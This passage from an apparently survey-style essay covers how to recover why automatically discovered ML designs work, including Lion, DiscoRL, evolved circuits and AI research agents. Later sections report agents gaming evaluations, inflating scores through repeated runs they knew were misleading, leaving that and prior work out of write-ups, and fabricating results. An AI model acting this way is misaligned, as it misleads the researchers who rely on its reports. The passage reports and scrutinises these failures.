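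| In the evolved program | In Lion | Grounds for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight statements without effect | Deleted | Software traced which statements the output depends on |
| A hyperbolic cosine, stored in *m* | Deleted | The next training step overwrites *m* before using it |
| Clipping and an arcsine, applied to the gradient | Deleted | Results were no worse without them |
| *m* / √(*m* · *m*) | sign(*m*) | The two are equal |
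| Two averaging steps, with constants 0.9 and 1.109 | One running average, with constant 0.99 | Algebra and rounding |

Most of these changes can be explained without theory. The arcsine was selected because it was in a program that scored well, but an ablation showed that it contributes nothing. It may have helped an ancestor of the program.

Lion has three steps. With *g* for the current gradient, *m* for the running average of past gradients and *θ* for the weights,

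*c* = *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*,

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λθ*),

*m* ← *β*₂*m* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*.

Here *β*₁ is 0.9, *β*₂ is 0.99, *η* is the learning rate, and *λ* sets the weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose one weight has *m* = −0.02 and a new gradient of 0.1. Then *c* = −0.018 + 0.010 = −0.008. Its sign is −1, so apart from the decay the weight rises by *η*, just as it would if *c* were −8.

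In the evolved program, the two averaging steps combine into a single average whose constant is 0.9 × 1.109 ≈ 0.998. Rounding 1.109 to 1.1 lowers that constant to 0.99, which shortens the average from roughly 560 steps to 100. The evolved program therefore doesn't justify 0.99 in particular, and Chen, Liang and colleagues themselves used 0.98 for language models.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" tests what Lion's two separate constants contribute by replacing both with a single one and training an image model, ViT-B/16. ImageNet accuracy was 80.77% with the original Lion, 79.54% when both constants were 0.9, and 79.90% when both were 0.99. AdamW, the optimizer Lion was meant to replace, reached 80.12%, so Lion would have been less accurate than AdamW without separate constants.

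Lion also uses less memory than AdamW, which is clear from its code. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, points out that AdamW stores two running averages for every weight and Lion stores one. For one image model, Chen, Liang and colleagues needed at least 16 chips with AdamW and only 8 with Lion.

### Why Lion works

The first explanation from Lion's inventors was that taking the sign of the update adds noise, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. A network trained with Lion had a higher training loss than one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but was about 2 points more accurate on new images. Its loss also rose less when the inventors added random noise to its weights. These results fit the explanation, though other differences between the optimizers could also have produced them.

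A firmer account came from Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. They proved that Lion minimizes the loss subject to a limit on the size of every weight:

minimize *f*(*θ*) subject to |*θ*ᵢ| ≤ 1/*λ* for every weight *i*.

The limit follows from the update rule. The sign term can push a weight outwards by at most *η* per step, while the decay pulls it back by *ηλ*|*θ*ᵢ|. If *λ* = 10 and a weight is at 0.3, the pull is 3*η*, so the weight shrinks by at least 2*η*. The pull equals the largest possible push at 0.1, which is 1/*λ*.

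Showing that Lion then minimizes the loss is harder, because the loss can rise from one step to the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues found another quantity that never rises. In a simplified version of Lion with very small steps, it is

*H* = *f*(*θ*) + *k*(Σᵢ|*m*ᵢ| − *λ*Σᵢ*m*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ),

where *k* is a positive constant and *m* averages the negative gradients. The bracket cannot be negative while the weights are within the limit. For any given weights its lowest possible value is zero, so pushing *H* down means pushing the loss down as well.

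Chen, Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training an image network. With *λ* = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. With *λ* = 20 the range was half as wide, and with no weight decay the weights kept growing. According to the theory, the final loss should get worse only when *λ* is so large that the limit on the weights excludes the best solution. In their experiments, the loss rose only when *λ* was above a threshold.

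If this mechanism is right, the effect should disappear when no weights would otherwise cross the limit. Chen, Liang and colleagues used *λ* = 10 for one image model, which caps the weights at 0.1. For their largest language model they used *λ* = 0.01, which caps them at 100, and trained weights are unlikely to come near that.

Other researchers have built on the result. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a solution of the constrained problem at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent, counted in steps. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) covers the case where a few gradients are extremely large. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies the same mathematics to Muon, a different optimizer, which makes the explanation more useful than if it fit only Lion.

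The theory still does not explain why Lion often beats AdamW, though on the largest language models in the original tests, Lion only matched the perplexity of the optimizer it was compared with. Chen, Liu and colleagues offer a likely reason for Lion's two constants. The constants give the current gradient about ten times its usual weight, which resembles Nesterov momentum, a well-understood way of speeding up training. An engineer can now say what Lion does, what its parts contribute and what the weight decay is for, but still has to test whether Lion helps on a new task.

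### A learning rule made of weights

Lion is readable because the search space consisted of programs. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead represents the learning rule as a neural network. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and a rule written by people usually specifies what the agent should predict, such as its total future reward, and how it should change its behaviour. In the new system, DiscoRL, some of the agent's predictions have no preset meaning. The learning rule is a second network that takes in the agent's experience and sets targets for the agent's predictions and behaviour. The system trains this network by favouring rules that produce successful agents.

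davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, reports that the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari video games and worked on games it was not trained on, including NetHack. A version trained on more varied environments performed even better.

Oh and colleagues examined what the predictions had come to mean and found that the predictions identify events some way ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's actions will be. This begins to explain how the rule works, and it makes sense that a learning rule would use such information. But engineers cannot yet predict from it in which environments the rule will fail. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* project released the rule in its code as a set of trained weights, so engineers cannot study it by deleting a line or analysing a formula.

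An earlier project, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), derived a formula from a learned rule. It started with a standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, and had a small network learn only one part of it, a function that restrains how far each update changes the agent's behaviour. The researchers studied the shape of the learned function and saw that it treats actions that turned out better than expected differently from those that turned out worse. They wrote a short formula with the same features. In simulated robot tasks, averaged over ten seeds, both the learned function and the formula beat PPO in most environments, although the network had trained on only one of them.

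That formula is much more useful to later researchers than the network. It takes a few lines of code and gives results similar to the network's, which is evidence that it captured most of what the network had learned. DiscoRL learns far more of the rule, which probably helps explain both why it performs so well and why a formula would be harder to find.

### The circuit that depended on its chip

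Recovering the design rationale went badly for a circuit evolved in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections a program can rearrange, to evolve a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Evolution could use only 100 cells and no clock, which made the task look impossible to a human designer, according to swisswuff.ch's *Creatures from primordial silicone [historical article]*. The cells respond within billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the circuit had no obvious way to measure time.

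Thompson's program loaded each candidate circuit onto the real chip and measured its output. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, after several thousand generations the circuit put out zero volts for one tone and five volts for the other, without mistakes.

The search selected this configuration because it had the best measured output. That reason is complete but useless, as it was for Karpathy's seed. Ablation was also easy, since one can hold a cell at a constant value and see whether the circuit still works. Many cells were unnecessary, but some had to stay even though no connection led from them to the working part of the circuit. These cells must have influenced the others by a physical route not shown in the wiring diagram, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) also notes that parts which looked unnecessary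 to a human were essential.

The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. The evolutionary search had tested candidates on one piece of silicon at room temperature, so the resulting circuit could rely on any property of that silicon, including ones that vary from chip to chip.

Layzell's *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998) explains that evolved circuits were hard to investigate on an FPGA because test equipment can reach only a small region of the chip. Layzell developed a platform that made them easier to study. Later analysis of Thompson's circuit answered some questions, but although researchers knew the causal contribution of individual cells, they could explain only part of the mechanism.

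### What made recovery possible

| Design | Furthest answer reached | Simpler equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS-type cells | Causal contribution | Random cells with two rules |
| Wide, shallow cells | Selection reason, with a mechanism for the quick training | None |
| RegNet | Causal contribution of general rules | A space with 6 free numbers in place of 16 |
| Lion | Mechanism for the weight decay, causal contribution for the two constants | A program of six statements |
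| DiscoRL | Part of a mechanism | None in the released code |
| Thompson's circuit | Causal contribution of single cells, part of a mechanism | None |

A short description of a design is useful only if it includes everything that affects the result. Lion's small size helped, because a few lines of code can be the subject of a theorem. Thompson's circuit was also small. *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* reports that its configuration had about 1,800 bits, far less information than a trained network contains. But those bits did not fully describe the circuit, because its behaviour also depended on the chip.

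When designs took little compute to rerun, researchers often had many variants to study as well. Radosavovic and colleagues could test a rule with the compute of five ordinary training runs. Wan and colleagues used tens of thousands of networks that others had already trained, although they found that about 200 would have been enough to reproduce most of their findings. Training 200 networks is realistic for small image networks. For a training recipe that takes weeks on thousands of processors, even ten full runs may be too many, so researchers would have to study smaller versions and hope that the same reasons apply.

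Variants can also reveal things that repeated runs of one design cannot. Training twenty copies of a DARTS cell with different seeds would show how accurate it is, but Shu and colleagues learned why searches preferred it by training cells with different wiring.

The simpler equivalent probably helped most, because it leaves fewer choices to explain. Chen, Liang and colleagues didn't have to explain the arcsine once they knew that Lion worked without it. Finding an equivalent takes judgement and experiments, and one may not exist. The explanation also applies only to the replacement, so anyone who still runs the original 21 statements has to explain the arcsine, the clipping and an average that lasts more than five times as long as Lion's.

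## Do AI research agents beat simple baselines?

Neural architecture search can return only the designs that people put in its search space. A research agent edits code, so it can replace the optimizer or rewrite the attention layers without anyone having listed those options. Zoph and Le's controller also had to learn from scores alone which filters work well. An agent's language model has already learned about most published techniques from its training text and can often propose a good one on its first attempt.

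A baseline that draws programs at random from a language model already includes the model's knowledge, because each draw is roughly what a competent programmer might write. If an elaborate system does no better than repeated draws from the same model, its search adds little, even if the model itself is useful.

Several studies use Karpathy's *autoresearch* task, which trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters in five-minute runs. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Fortune reports that in two days an agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and sped up its training by 11%.

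Performance improved, but that doesn't show whether the agent did better than a simpler method would have on the same budget, or whether each of the 20 changes contributed. Researchers have studied this last question the least.

### Drawing programs at random

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple ways of searching for programs with a language model. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times, runs every program it writes and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a few earlier programs that ran without errors, picked at random regardless of score, and prompts it for new ones.

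One study compared two simple baselines, independent sampling and sequential sampling, with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source harness. A harness is the program around a language model that organizes its search, memory and experiments. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings and chooses which earlier programs to build on, while independent sampling has no settings of its own and sequential sampling has three. The study tested each method on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

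Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues count ties as successes, which gives independent sampling 4 out of 9 and sequential sampling 6 out of 9. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a repeat might change some of these results. The simple methods were competitive, but the evidence that either is better than ShinkaEvolve is weak.

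One problem, the uncertainty inequality, shows why the methods finished so close together. All three reached the same bound, 0.3521, where lower is better and the previous record was 0.3523. Human researchers then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the search had improved on the previous record. In architecture search, too, the search space had often mattered more than the search strategy.

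Hints in the prompt can also contribute to an agent's results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and several hints, including one to place larger circles in the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published bound in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If the winning program puts large circles in the centre, the reason may be a person's hint, which an engineer would never find from the code and scores without the prompt.

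Gideoni and colleagues also looked at searches for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a question. The searches scored each candidate scaffold on only three passes through a set of mathematics competition questions. When the researchers rescored the winners with ten passes, the validation scores fell, as expected when winners are picked from noisy scores. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were then indistinguishable. Both did worse on the test questions than taking the most common of several answers.

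### Agents against classical tuning

Classical optimizers, an older kind of baseline, adjust a fixed list of numerical settings without using any knowledge of machine learning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the *autoresearch* task. For the classical methods, a script extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's code, such as network depth and several learning rates, and people set the allowed ranges.

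One of these methods, TPE, estimates which settings are common among good trials and rare among bad ones, and tries similar ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards the draws that score well. Each method ran with three seeds and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU. The table shows most of the results, including some for larger and smaller language models.

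| Method | Language model | Bits per byte, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with a language model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent editing the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| SMAC, another classical method | None | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
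| Agent editing the code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Karpathy's starting code | None | about 0.991 |

TPE's lead over the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error. By the replication formula given earlier, confirming a difference that small would take around 1,100 runs of each method, so this is a tie. The agent did no better than TPE even though it could change anything in the program and TPE adjusted only 14 numbers. Perhaps the starting code already contained most of the structural improvements that help at this size.

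The agent that had to choose values for the same 14 settings barely improved on the starting code and did worse than random search. It changed the settings very little from one trial to the next. Two other methods that used the Qwen model saw the full history of failed trials, yet they ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE.

Centaur combines a classical optimizer, CMA-ES, with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of trials the language model receives the optimizer's internal state and can replace the proposal. With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE is about twice the standard error, which is decent evidence given only three seeds.

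Classical tuning looks much worse on other targets. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) kept Karpathy's program but had each search minimize one of nine quantities, such as parameter count, training time or serving memory, while keeping the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 experiments. TPE, the classical tuner, finished last, behind six harnesses that ran on Claude Opus 5. It cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the best harness reached 13.2 million.

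The gap exists partly because agents found ways to store one block of layers and apply it eight times, with separate learned multipliers each time. No choice of preset numbers can produce that design. TPE therefore lost mainly because its search space left out the designs that save the most, though its search method may have been good.

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. In prediction tasks on four tabular datasets, with 50 trials each, a loop like *autoresearch* ended 0.1% behind classical tuning of a model's usual settings. The researchers then had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 write alternative code for each stage of the model, and let TPE choose among the alternatives. This beat classical tuning by 1.3%. The agent had contributed good options, but TPE was better at choosing between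 them. Like Puzzle, this method also leaves a list of the alternatives at every stage.

### Were the agents only tuning?

Some critics suspect that agents mostly adjust numbers. If so, agents restricted to adjusting numbers should do about as well as unrestricted ones. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on scientific problems. In their main experiment, agents had eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours to improve the best published model on each of 20 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by 10.4% on average.

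These gains are more trustworthy than an agent's own report, because Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the agent and had a separate agent do the scoring. They did this after a pilot study in which agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting results on a favourable subset of the test data or writing the final outputs directly into the code.

On six benchmarks, they also ran Opus 4.6 with the same budget but allowed it only random search and TPE over the existing settings. The table compares the improvements over the published models. The middle column averages four runs.

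| Benchmark | Unrestricted agent | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (classifying changing stars and other sources) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (activity of DNA sequences) | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (properties of chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (flow in power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the agent's gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains. So the agent did more than tune, although much of the rest was routine engineering. On Mars-Bench, for example, most of the gain came from replacing one well-known object detector with another. The agents nevertheless tended to present standard techniques as creative ideas.

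The PFDelta benchmark measures how badly a predicted flow violates the physics of the power grid. In only two of the four runs, the agent added a version of that measure to the training objective. Those two runs improved the result by about 65%, compared with about 30% for the other two. The change makes engineering sense because it trains the network on what the benchmark measures.

The comparison lacks a baseline like that of Gideoni and colleagues, which here would mean asking Opus 4.6 for many independent changes to the original code and keeping the best. The experiment shows that structural changes helped, but finding them may not have required 12 hours of trying things and reading the results.

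Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, makes a stronger claim for architecture from a much larger record. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They chose a pretrained network to extract features from each frame (the backbone), an encoder to combine the features over time, and the training settings. Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and computed

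*η*² = variation in scores between groups / total variation in scores.

The answer was 0.94, which Li reads as architecture explaining 94% of the variance and tuning only 6%.

The value of *η*² depends on which experiments the agents happened to run. If they run hundreds with an excellent backbone and hundreds with a terrible one, most of the variation will lie between groups, even if careful tuning would matter a lot to anyone using the excellent one. When Li drew ten experiments from each group to make the groups equal in size, *η*² fell to 0.50. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The 94% thus mostly reflects the single decision to use a backbone trained on video.

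Li's baselines have problems too. Over 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a score with a maximum of 1) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for designs drawn at random from the search space. But Li started counting after the last of four software bugs had been fixed. By then the agents had seen thousands of results and had known for days that V-JEPA 2 worked well, so the two budgets were far from equal. When Li shuffled the agents' later proposals into a random order, the best of 50 averaged 0.988, slightly above the agents' 0.985. This suggests that the agents made good proposals but gained no visible benefit from the order in which they tried them.

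The bugs also matter for recovering a rationale. One contaminated the test data for 8,730 experiments, and another made the program ignore the loss function that the agents had chosen. A third made it average the features over time when the configuration specified a learned weighting. Li sensibly computed the 94% only from experiments after the repairs. For most of the campaign, though, it would have been wrong to credit the learned weighting in a log entry, because the program wasn't using it.

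### Do elaborate harnesses help?

The *Arena* results let readers compare harnesses that use the same language model. Chen, Ge and colleagues included a plain baseline, Sequential Search, which keeps one program, tries one change at a time and adopts those that improve it. This is essentially Karpathy's loop. The Elo ratings in the table come from comparing the harnesses in pairs on each of the nine targets. The ratings for the two models are separate, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

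| Harness | How it organizes the search | Elo with Claude Opus 5 | Elo with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | A team of agents | 1729 | 1299 |
| Sequential Search | One program, one change at a time | 1688 | 1702 |
| Arbor | A tree of hypotheses | 1632 | 1460 |
| GEAR | An evolving population | 1622 | 1835 |
| Beam Search | Up to four programs side by side | 1439 | 1423 |
| Heuresis | An archive of diverse programs | 1350 | 1281 |
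| TPE | Preset settings, no language model | 1039 | – |

Sequential Search came second with both models. AutoScientists came first with Opus 5 but fifth with GPT-6 Astra, where GEAR won. Part of that drop is due to unused budget, since AutoScientists ran only about 30 of its 100 experiments per target with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 85 with Opus 5. Arbor ran about 15. The ratings are based on only nine targets, and every candidate trained with the same seed, 42. With Opus 5, AutoScientists beat Sequential Search on six of the nine targets, which is weak evidence that a team of agents is better.

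GEAR's win with GPT-6 Astra is more convincing, because GEAR and Sequential Search both used the full budget and GEAR did better on seven of nine targets. A good harness can help, but no harness in this comparison helped reliably with both models. These models are much newer than the Gemini 2.5 family that Gideoni and colleagues used, so simple search has stayed competitive as models have improved.

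*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* tests one harness by removing parts of it. The task was to lower the bits per byte of a language model that had to fit in 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight GPUs. The starting recipe scored 1.0810. After 200 trials, ten agents with different specialities, such as architecture or optimization, had reached 1.0731. Ten identical agents reached 1.0745, and a single agent reached 1.0754. The single agent achieved about 70% of the specialists' improvement.

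Removing the shared record of earlier trials worsened the result most. The specialists could still see the best score so far, but not what others had tried or why it had failed, and they reached only 1.0774. More than 60% of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% when they had the record. Each of these results comes from one run, so the differences between ten specialists, ten identical agents and one agent could be partly luck. The effect of the record is larger and has an obvious explanation. The record could also help anyone who has to justify a design later, because it contains the rejected alternatives.

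Written instructions can also help. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents guidance on reviewing the literature, keeping the GPUs busy and checking every hour whether they had drifted into minor adjustments. The average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex running on GPT-5.4. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller on other benchmarks.

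### Did each retained change contribute?

Most of these studies compare finished programs, which can contain dozens of changes. Some of those changes may have helped only under the conditions of the search. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six winning programs from *Arena*, whose searches had trained every candidate for ten minutes, and trained them again for an hour. All six finished behind the original program. One of them, which had lowered its learning rate almost to zero by minute 27, stayed ahead until about minute 51 and ended at 0.9478 bits per byte against the original's 0.9295.

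The search favored an early drop in the learning rate because it stopped training at ten minutes, which is a reason not to use the early drop when training for an hour. Other discoveries held up better. When an agent could choose from a library of ideas from all the searches and adapt them to one-hour training, it produced a model of the original size that scored 0.9112. This score again comes from a combination of ideas, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

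*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) comes closest to testing the reasons for individual changes. Wijaya adapted *autoresearch* to three kinds of data: drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, protein sequences, and English text. The models were small, with about 8.6 million parameters, and each trained for five minutes. An agent running on GPT-5.4 performed about 100 experiments per run.

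The study has 3,106 training runs under four conditions. In one, the agent could change both the architecture and the training settings. In another it could change only the settings. A third drew architectures at random and kept the default settings, and the fourth was the unmodified program. This makes it possible to split the agent's gain into two parts:

total gain = (default − tuning only) + (tuning only − full agent),

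where each term is the average best score in bits per byte. On text the scores were 1.153, 1.147 and 1.123, so tuning accounts for 0.006 of the gain and architecture for 0.024.

| Data | Total gain | Share from tuning | Share from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.0102 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 0.0098 | 6% | 94% |
| Text | 0.0299 | 19% | 81% |

For molecules, the agent did better when it could not change the architecture. Wijaya attributes this to the default design already being close to the best possible, so the trials used for structural changes would have been more useful for tuning. The shares for proteins mean little, because all the conditions finished within 0.3% of each other. On text, changing the architecture clearly helped, but the agent did not find improvements significantly faster than random architecture search did. With only three random runs, though, the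 comparison could easily miss a difference.

The 13 runs with the full agent produced different designs, which clustered by type of data. The molecule networks tended to be shallow and wide, with every position able to attend to the whole string. The text networks kept only one of the five sets of keys and values that attention normally uses. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels to see how often such clusters arise by chance, gave *p* = 0.004.

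An engineer who saw only the five molecule runs could easily explain their common features. The molecules are short strings with an alphabet of 37 symbols, so a model of them presumably needs less depth. Atoms that are far apart in the string can be neighbours in the molecule, so each position should have access to all the others. The agreement between separate runs would seem to confirm this explanation.

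Wijaya tested that kind of story by training each design on the other kinds of data. The table gives the change in bits per byte compared with the design the agent found for that data. A positive number means the borrowed design did worse.

| Design found for | Trained on molecules | Trained on proteins | Trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | – | −0.08% | −0.02% |
| Proteins | −0.71% | – | +0.80% |
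| Text | +0.05% | −0.15% | – |

The protein design did better on molecules than the molecule design, and the molecule design matched the text design on text. Wijaya also classified the agent's 41 innovations, and all 41 transferred with a loss of less than 1%. So at this scale, the plausible explanation that each domain needed its own design would have been false, even though it is consistent with the repeated runs. The skip connections in DARTS cells were similarly misleading, because they also recurred with every new seed.

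Wijaya attributes the clusters to path dependence. Early results differ between molecules and text, so the agent tries different things next and ends up with a different design, although either design would have worked. This seems partly right, but luck in the order of experiments can't fully explain the clusters, since it would have scattered the designs regardless of the data. Something must have pushed all the molecule runs in the same direction, perhaps the early scores, as Wijaya suggests, or the language model's priors about what suits molecules. The agent did use four of five known molecular modelling techniques in its molecule runs, but it also used three of the same five in its text runs.

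The 1% limit is also loose compared with the agent's total gain over the default, which was about 2.6% on text and 1.7% on molecules. The protein design's 0.80% loss on text equals roughly 30% of the agent's gain there. A change that does nothing would transfer perfectly, so passing this test is no evidence that a change is useful. The short training runs add some doubt as well. In a check on 20 molecule designs, the ranking after five minutes agreed only moderately with the ranking after two hours (a rank correlation of 0.54).

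Given the results of Wijaya's experiment, an engineer who inherits the molecule design can stop claiming that molecules require it. The engineer still needs ablations to find out whether the design's gated layers or extra width have any effect.

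## Can the explanations that research agents write be trusted?

Architecture-search programs left no written reasons, but a research agent writes prose throughout its work. Someone who inherits its design may find four kinds of text. A plan, written before an experiment, states what the agent intends to try. The transcript records the agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. A change note is a sentence or two accompanying an edit, like the statements of intent in the loops of He and colleagues. The final paper presents the finished design to readers.

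The invented gate example shows why it matters when an explanation is written. Suppose the agent had written at step 39 that a gate starting at 0.1 should remove a spike in the loss during the first 300 training steps. If the spike then disappeared, that would be some evidence for the explanation, because the prediction could have failed. The same sentence written after the score had risen would be much weaker evidence, because the agent could have found an explanation for almost any result.

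| Record | When the agent writes it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the result | What the agent expected, and which alternatives it had in mind |
| Transcript | During the work | What the agent had seen and written when it made a decision |
| Change note | With the edit, or after the score is in | The purpose the agent gives for one change |
| Final paper | At the end | The argument for the finished design |

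### What the InnovationEval write-ups left out

InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organization Epoch AI, allows a direct comparison between agents' transcripts and their final write-ups. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe its early results. They gave each of two agents 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training on text. One agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and the agents had no internet access.

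On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating near-identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good designs. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both agents had recognized the problem and continued anyway. The table compares what the transcripts and the write-ups contained.

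| Subject | Transcript | Write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's repeated runs | "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) | A passing mention, for some metrics only |
| Sol's repeated runs | Recognition that they would inflate the score | Nothing |
| Earlier methods | Reasoning that built on them | Barely any acknowledgement |

Both agents also described their mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. But the agents left out that their methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A reader could therefore have checked each sentence against the code, found nothing wrong, and still been misled about the methods.

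An engineer who inherited Fable 5's method with only the write-up would have a detailed explanation of an effect that does not exist. The reported improvement came from lucky runs, so the method was selected for much the same reason as Karpathy's seed 137. With Sol's method, the engineer would lose something more useful, the connection to earlier techniques. The method worked a little, apparently because it copied those techniques, and an engineer would look in the literature on them for evidence that they work and for the conditions in which they fail.

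A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It partially reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score of any agent. Its transcript shows that it searched the starting code for "SDPO", but its write-up never mentioned the name. The agent had a good reason for its design, that published evidence already supported it, and left that reason out.

Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In each case, the write-up misleads an engineer who is trying to recover the rationale. However, the evidence comes from a single research task, and agents with a different goal can report their work differently.

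### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The final papers written by automated research systems have had problems since the first such systems. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced The AI Scientist in 2024 as a system that automates research from idea to finished paper, and published results from an improved version in *Nature* in March 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the second version's papers went to blind review at a 2025 ICLR conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI's team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

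Beel, Kan and Baumgart independently evaluated the first version of The AI Scientist in 2025. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) adds that 42% of the experiments failed and that the review scores did not reveal the inventions. It also cites a list of failures published by The AI Scientist's own developers, which includes that a system can present the effect of a bug in its code as an insight. The paper then proposes a mechanism to explain the effect, when the bug should have been fixed.

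Later counts are also high. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalidated results. For its own test, nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. A language model compared each follow-up with the agent's code, logs and result files. Only 21 of the 135 follow-ups passed this integrity check.

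Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined what had gone wrong in the others. Checks that the paper matched the code failed most often, at 52%. One agent reported 400 passes through the training data when its logs showed 320. Another described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. Any explanation of how that term helped would have described something that wasn't running, as with the learned weighting in Li's experiments. Checks for cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, almost never failed.

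Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 211 reported results by hand and found that 158 came from the experiment the paper named. Of the other 53, 6 were missing from the agent's files and 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a single seed's result in place of an average, or the baseline's score in place of the new method's. The sample over-represents numbers that are easy to trace, but even after correction for this, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were misplaced rather than missing.

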